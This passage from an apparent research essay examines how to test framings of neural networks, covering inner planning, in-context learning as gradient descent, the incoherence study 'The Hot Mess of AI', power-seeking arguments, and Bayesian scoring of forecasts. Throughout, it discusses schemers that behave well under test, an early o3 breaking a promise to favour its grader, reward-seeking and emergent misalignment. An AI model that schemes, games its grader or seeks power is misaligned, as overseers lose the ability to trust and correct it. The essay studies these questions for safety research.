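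These models were small, and Jacopin's method for finding features differed from that of Lindsey and colleagues and could miss a plan. Together with the Qwen3 results, Jacopin's results suggest that this kind of planning depends on model size, though differences in method may explain part of the contrast.

Choosing a word in advance also requires much less than a search. Two candidate words were active in Claude at once, but the experiments don't show that it worked out a line for each word and compared the lines.

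### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that the network does this by running gradient descent as it processes the prompt. If this were true in general, every language model that learns in context would contain an inner optimizer.

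The idea comes from a neat piece of algebra. Suppose a prompt lists pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and asks which y goes with a new x. We could fit the rule y = wx by starting at w = 0 and taking one step of gradient descent on half the total squared error. This gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction is

wx = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢx)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer can compute this prediction exactly. Attention adds up values from earlier positions, weighting each by how well its position matches the current one. Here the values are the yᵢ, and the product xᵢx measures the match.

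So a transformer can run a step of gradient descent, and the 2022 paper gives strong evidence that some learn to do so when trained on simple regression tasks. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) likewise describes the evidence as coming from networks trained on random linear regression problems. Unlike pre-training on ordinary text, such training directly rewards a good regression method.

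Two papers from 2023 examined the claim for ordinary language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared learning from a prompt with real gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. They also responded differently to the order of the examples. The sum above is the same in any order, whereas GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks depended heavily on order. (Order alone can't settle the matter, because gradient descent that takes one example at a time depends on it too.)

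*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found a problem with the evidence that in-context learning resembles gradient descent. Untrained networks, which can't learn from a prompt, got similar scores to trained ones on the measures researchers had used to compare the two processes.

The regression experiments are still good evidence that training can produce an inner optimizer, but it was a mistake to apply their result to models trained on ordinary text. Even if the result did apply, the inner objective would be to fit the examples in the current prompt, which is very different from a lasting goal.

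### Do models fail like agents with the wrong goal?

A capable system with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

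Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence can rise while a model improves. Suppose the variance is 1 and the bias falls from 2 to 1. The total error falls from 5 to 2, but incoherence rises from 1/5 to 1/2.

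The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one of the disconnection questions differently nearly every time.

Their most robust finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, they split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain the finding, though a model might write more because it is already confused.

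Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

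Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If both bias and variance are 1, an average of four answers has a variance of 0.25, and incoherence falls from 50% to 20%. Averaging is useful for exam questions but often impossible for an agent, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

### What the critics objected to

Critics first objected to the word "incoherence." People usually call someone incoherent for losing track of their aims or working against them, but this measure compares separate attempts at one task. A program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. One critic said a rock would too, though Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone gives it a task. A nearly perfect model whose few errors are random counts as highly incoherent. The measure could also count a good rock-paper-scissors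 player as incoherent for deliberately varying its moves. One critic compared the name to McDermott's wishful mnemonics.

Critics also objected that the main finding is almost trivial. Harder tasks cause more slips, and nobody has a reason to expect wrong goals to become more common at the same rate, so slips should make up a larger share of errors. They also pointed out that bias can come from a lack of ability, since a weak model may always pick the same misleading answer without having any goal.

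Hägele and colleagues had also argued that optimizers of a fixed loss make up a vanishingly small share ("measure zero") of all systems that change over time. Critics replied, as is usual with counting arguments, that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare and that training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that almost every interesting property is rare in this sense, and said the point was that developers have to work hard to get each one.

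Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, and later versions use the narrower term "error-incoherence". They also revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They still think it is worth measuring what kind of error remains, because they say developers work to reduce the total error without really trying to change how it divides into bias and variance.

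The question is reasonable, but these tasks gave a system with a wrong goal few chances to act on it. On a multiple-choice question about chemistry, a system that wants power has no reason to prefer one wrong option to another. A schemer would try to answer correctly, so its only errors would be honest mistakes, and its incoherence could be high. Sohl-Dickstein argues that scheming would appear as bias because a schemer consistently brings about something its developers don't want, but that is true only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test.

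Low incoherence wouldn't establish a goal either. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so it might be looking for red things instead of doors. If we ran it 30 times in one maze, it could succeed every time whether it was looking for doors, looking for red things or repeating a fixed series of turns. Testing it in different mazes, with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, would separate these possibilities.

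### What follows for arguments about power-seeking

The usual argument for power-seeking is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, so a system that plans for such a goal will try to get them. Training optimizes a network, but that doesn't show that the network plans, just as a bottle cap is optimized to keep liquid in but doesn't plan. A network that never plans can still acquire resources, though, because training can reinforce the habit.

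Evidence of inner search makes one step of the argument more plausible, since a system that searches can find strategies that nobody showed it. But the danger depends on what the system searches through and what it searches for. Leela's network searches through chess moves, so looking further ahead would never lead it to acquire computers. The danger also depends on whether the result of the search controls what the system does, and in Leela it sometimes doesn't.

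Even if a network did no search internally, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because the system around it might search instead. Leela's hand-written search program, given enough time, finds winning moves that the network rates poorly. A language model can write out several plans and carry out the best one.

The argument relies most heavily on a lasting goal, and none of the search experiments tested for one. If the pattern in *The Hot Mess of AI* also holds for much more capable systems, separate copies would be less likely to pursue the same unintended goal, and each copy would be less likely to stick to one. A long, coordinated bid for power would then be less likely. The pattern would offer less protection against harm that a single run can cause. If one run in 10,000 does something drastic, a million runs will produce about 100 such cases.

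The pattern also wouldn't help if developers mistakenly trained a system towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved little error of this kind. If the training objective is wrong, they expect greater capability to reduce both the variance and the system's departures from that objective. The system would then make fewer random mistakes while consistently pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

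## How to test a framing before relying on it

Much of the argument over *The Hot Mess of AI* was about what a high incoherence score meant, and it took place after the results were in. Researchers can settle most questions of this kind in advance. One way to do this takes seven steps, from stating the claim to recording its limits. Each step has an example from experiments on neural networks, in which someone either took the step or would have benefited from it.

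### Say which features carry over

Every framing uses some features of a familiar object and leaves out others. In Hesse's terms, we should say which part of the neutral analogy the argument relies on.

Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG borrows three features: the model is smaller than its training text, it has lost detail, and it fills the gaps with made-up material. Only the third gives a reason to distrust its answers. But a language model's probabilities can show where it is uncertain, and the photocopier in Chiang's essay had no equivalent. Anyone who had listed these features in 2023 could have seen that the third was doubtful, well before models appeared with hallucination rates as low as 4%.

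### Name the object

"Neural networks can't plan" could be a claim about at least four different things. The table gives a better-supported claim about each.

| Object | Claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A Transformer can learn an entry of a rule that it never saw | Whether a given language model does so |
| Base model | It won't steer a story to make the text easier to predict | What it does once its own output earns a score |
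| Trained assistant | It tilts a described coin flip towards the task it prefers | Whether the preference belongs to the character or the network |
| Whole system, with its tools | It can prove theorems that nobody had proved | How much of the success comes from search and checking |

Even two models of the same kind can differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one model's mechanism should carry over to another model. The two mechanisms might match in what they do, when they appear in training, where they are in the model, how they connect to other parts or which region of weight space they occupy.

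Trott looked for attention heads (parts of an attention layer) that focus on the previous token in four sizes of a small language model, with nine random starts for each size. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more. A researcher who had studied one of these models could have predicted when such a head would form in another, but not reliably where.

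The inputs matter too. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified kind of input, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but rarely in ordinary conversation.

### Fix the prediction before looking

The prediction has to be one that a rival framing rejects. It also needs a threshold, a deadline and a way to decide borderline cases. Turner's criteria for a reward optimizer include a 70% threshold and rules about how the model was trained, though people could still argue about what counts as "a wide range of situations".

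Even a forecast about a video game can be hard to resolve. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast with 80% confidence that AI wouldn't play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The forecast ruled out special fine-tuning and any unusually helpful software around the model. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which its author thinks is not far from a child's time, so the forecast seems to have failed. If only Opus had finished, the result would have been debatable, because "as well as" leaves unclear whether speed counts.

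### Find a case where the rival must fail

Gray used XOR because predicting from similar patterns can't give the right answer for the hidden entry. To check that the similarity methods weren't failing for lack of information, Gray gave a random forest the same rows and supervision as the Transformer. The forest got every visible pattern right and at most 0.4% of the hidden ones.

Another of Gray's controls shows that a researcher could accidentally leak the answers in a test like this and be unable to tell from the score. For Rule D, Gray hid the missing entries only in the first predicted row, so the network could learn the answers from later rows. Its accuracy on those entries was 99.3%, compared with 96.7% when they were properly hidden.

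### Change the supposed cause

If a framing implies that a belief, a feature or a kind of training text causes some behaviour, researchers should change the supposed cause and check whether the behaviour changes with it. Gray did this with the network that had to identify two operations from five numbers. Replacing the numbers that reveal one operation usually made the network name the new operation (77 to 100% of the time, depending on the operation) and keep the other one.

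Changing the cause in both directions is safer than changing it in only one. In Højmark and colleagues' promise test, documents saying that the grader rewards finishing no matter what made an early version of o3 break its promise much less often than it had before any documents. Someone who had tried only those documents might have concluded that the model defies its grader.

The researchers suspect that the talk of honesty in both sets of documents made the model more honest. The opposite documents lowered the rate further, so the early version did lean slightly towards its grader.

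### Try the measure on a known answer

Højmark and colleagues' first method failed this check. They trained some models to please a known authority, then fine-tuned each model on documents about a single authority's preferences. The models changed their coding style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders was fine-tuned on documents in which EU law required a certain style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leaders must support EU law.

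When the grader and the users were in conflict, the method measured a gap of 81 percentage points between them for the model trained to please the grader, at least on short programming problems.

A measure should also give a negative result when the thing it measures is absent. Neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many standard methods for explaining neural networks, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In their chess study, Jenner and colleagues checked for this by also testing their classifier on a network with random weights, where it did far worse.

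Evidence for personas needs the same care, even when it comes from changing a model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes causal analyses among the methods that can mislead, so comparisons with random directions, like Nadaf's, are important.

### Record where the framing stops

janus's argument that a base model won't steer its text stops applying once a grader scores what the model writes. A person who had noted this limit would not have used the argument to predict how an assistant behaves after reward training.

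The limit has to be on record before the framing fails, because an exception added afterwards can rescue any framing.

### How to score a result

Bayes' rule gives the credit that each framing deserves:

new odds = old odds × P(result | framing A) / P(result | framing B)

Suppose people using framing A gave a result a probability of 80%, and people using framing B gave it 20%. If the result occurs, the odds of A over B are multiplied by four. Someone who began with even odds should then be 80% confident in A over B, while someone who began at 1 to 9 should be only about 31% confident. If the result does not occur, the odds are divided by four.

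If a framing's supporters would have accepted either outcome of a test, the result is not evidence for the framing. Truthful AI found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests caused almost no broad misalignment on its selected questions. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that some Anthropic models meant to be purely helpful, without safety guardrails, were somewhat misaligned. A supporter of the persona account could explain GPT-4o by saying that a character who does what it's told needn't be malicious, and the Anthropic models by saying that anyone willing to help with anything is probably a bit sinister. Unless its supporters predict in advance which character each kind of training will select, the account doesn't change what anyone expects, and the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1.

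Hindsight inflates the first figure. One supporter of the simulation framing wrote that it had made emergent misalignment obvious more than a year in advance, and quoted an earlier post warning that reward training would strengthen any manipulative habit that won high ratings. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns bad behaviour that training rewards directly, not the spread of bad behaviour from code to unrelated subjects.

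Suppose the supporter says, after seeing the result, that the framing gave it a probability of 80%. Beforehand, the same person might have given 50% to a careless beginner, 20% to no broad change and only 30% to a villain, the result that occurred. If a rival framing gave that result 20%, the evidence favors the supporter's framing by 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Over five independent results with the same probabilities, the inflated 80% would give odds of 1,024 to 1, while 30% would give less than 8 to 1.

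Multiplying the ratios like this works only if the results are independent. Højmark and colleagues measured three features of coding style and found that the results were quite strongly correlated. This suggests that the method isn't just picking up a quirk of one feature, but it also means that three successes at 4 to 1 would be much weaker evidence than 64 to 1.

### When two framings are both right

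Scoring framings makes sense only if they disagree about the same thing. In 2019, Tsai and colleagues described attention as a kernel smoother, which takes a weighted average of values and gives more weight to those that match better. This is close to the interpolation picture. Gray agrees that attention works roughly this way, but shows that a standard Transformer block, which combines attention with an ordinary layer, can compute any rule of three neighbouring bits exactly.

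XOR shows how the two fit together. Attention can average the three bits, which gives a third of their sum s. The next layer can then compute

s − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2)

For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, which is XOR. The smoothing picture correctly describes the attention layer, and the exact-rule picture correctly describes the whole block. They would conflict only if someone claimed that the whole block merely smooths, and then we could use the hidden XOR entry to decide between them.

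### What forecasting records test

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than framings because they come with dates and numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

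| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

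Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

We can learn more about forecasters than about framings from these records, because people can reach the same number for different reasons. Todd blames two mistakes for his early misses, and neither depends on whether a network is a simulator or an interpolator. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that, while scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

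A forecaster can even do well without any picture of how networks work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants in a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. That result covers 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities outside AI. In AI, a system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

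In the tournament, participants' accuracy on these short-term questions also didn't correlate with their beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't tell from a good record so far whose view of those risks to trust.

A forecast can test a framing if the forecaster gives reasons. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. His reasoning resembles the claim that networks can only interpolate, and his missed forecast counts against that claim. The survey of AI researchers would have been more informative if it had also included a question about how much each answer depended on such a belief.

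### Should analogies count at all?

Some people in the debate about AI risk think analogies should carry almost no weight. One critic collected ten of them, including comparisons with octopuses, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice, and argued that they give the impression that someone has a detailed model of AI when nobody does.

The critic mainly objects that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. For example, one researcher compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem friendly but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. The comparison shows that good treatment doesn't guarantee a safe result, but not that a bad result is likely. A golden retriever would have given the opposite impression. We could find a frightening animal whether or not AI was dangerous, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and isn't evidence either way.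 The critic would accept analogies as evidence only if someone collected all the relevant cases and counted how they turned out.

Others replied that the systems in question don't exist yet, so nobody can study them directly. The critic had also described a future in which people deliberately shape AIs to fill human roles, and called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One respondent objected that this was an appeal to intuition, without an explicit model or concrete predictions, and so no better than an analogy. An analogy at least lets people see what it assumes and where they disagree. Another respondent suggested always giving a rival analogy as well and explaining why one's own is closer.

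The critic is right about evidence, and the replies are right that some comparison is unavoidable. Extrapolation is better than analogy when there is a measured trend to extend, as the tournament suggests. But we have no such trend for whether a system much more capable than people would obey them. An analogy can help us choose what to test in today's systems there, but it can't supply the 80% in the scoring rule.

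### How much testing a decision needs

Suppose a company wants to drop a safety precaution because some framing implies that it's unnecessary. Let p be the probability that the framing is right on this point, c the cost of keeping a precaution that nobody needs, and C the cost of dropping one that somebody does. Dropping it makes sense only if

p / (1 − p) > C / c

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, the odds in favour of the framing have to exceed 100 to 1 to justify skipping the precaution. Starting from even odds, that takes four independent results that each favour the framing by 4 to 1, or 12 that each favour it by 1.5 to 1. No framing of neural networks has that much evidence for its claims about safety.

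Relying too much on an alarming framing also does harm. A developer convinced by a counting argument that its model is a schemer might shelve a useful system, or spend its safety budget looking for a secret long-term plan when the model has only learned to produce what its grader scores highly. The same rule applies, with the wasted effort weighed against the missed danger. Someone who is only choosing the next experiment needs to do very little testing, because a bad choice may waste no more than a week's work.

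Some claims can't be tested well enough in time. For example, a capable scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. In such cases, developers can look for precautions that work whichever framing is right. During the hacking exercises of 2026, a network that was actually cut off from the internet would have protected the outside organizations whether the Claude models were playing contestants, believed they were in a simulation or cared only about finishing the task.
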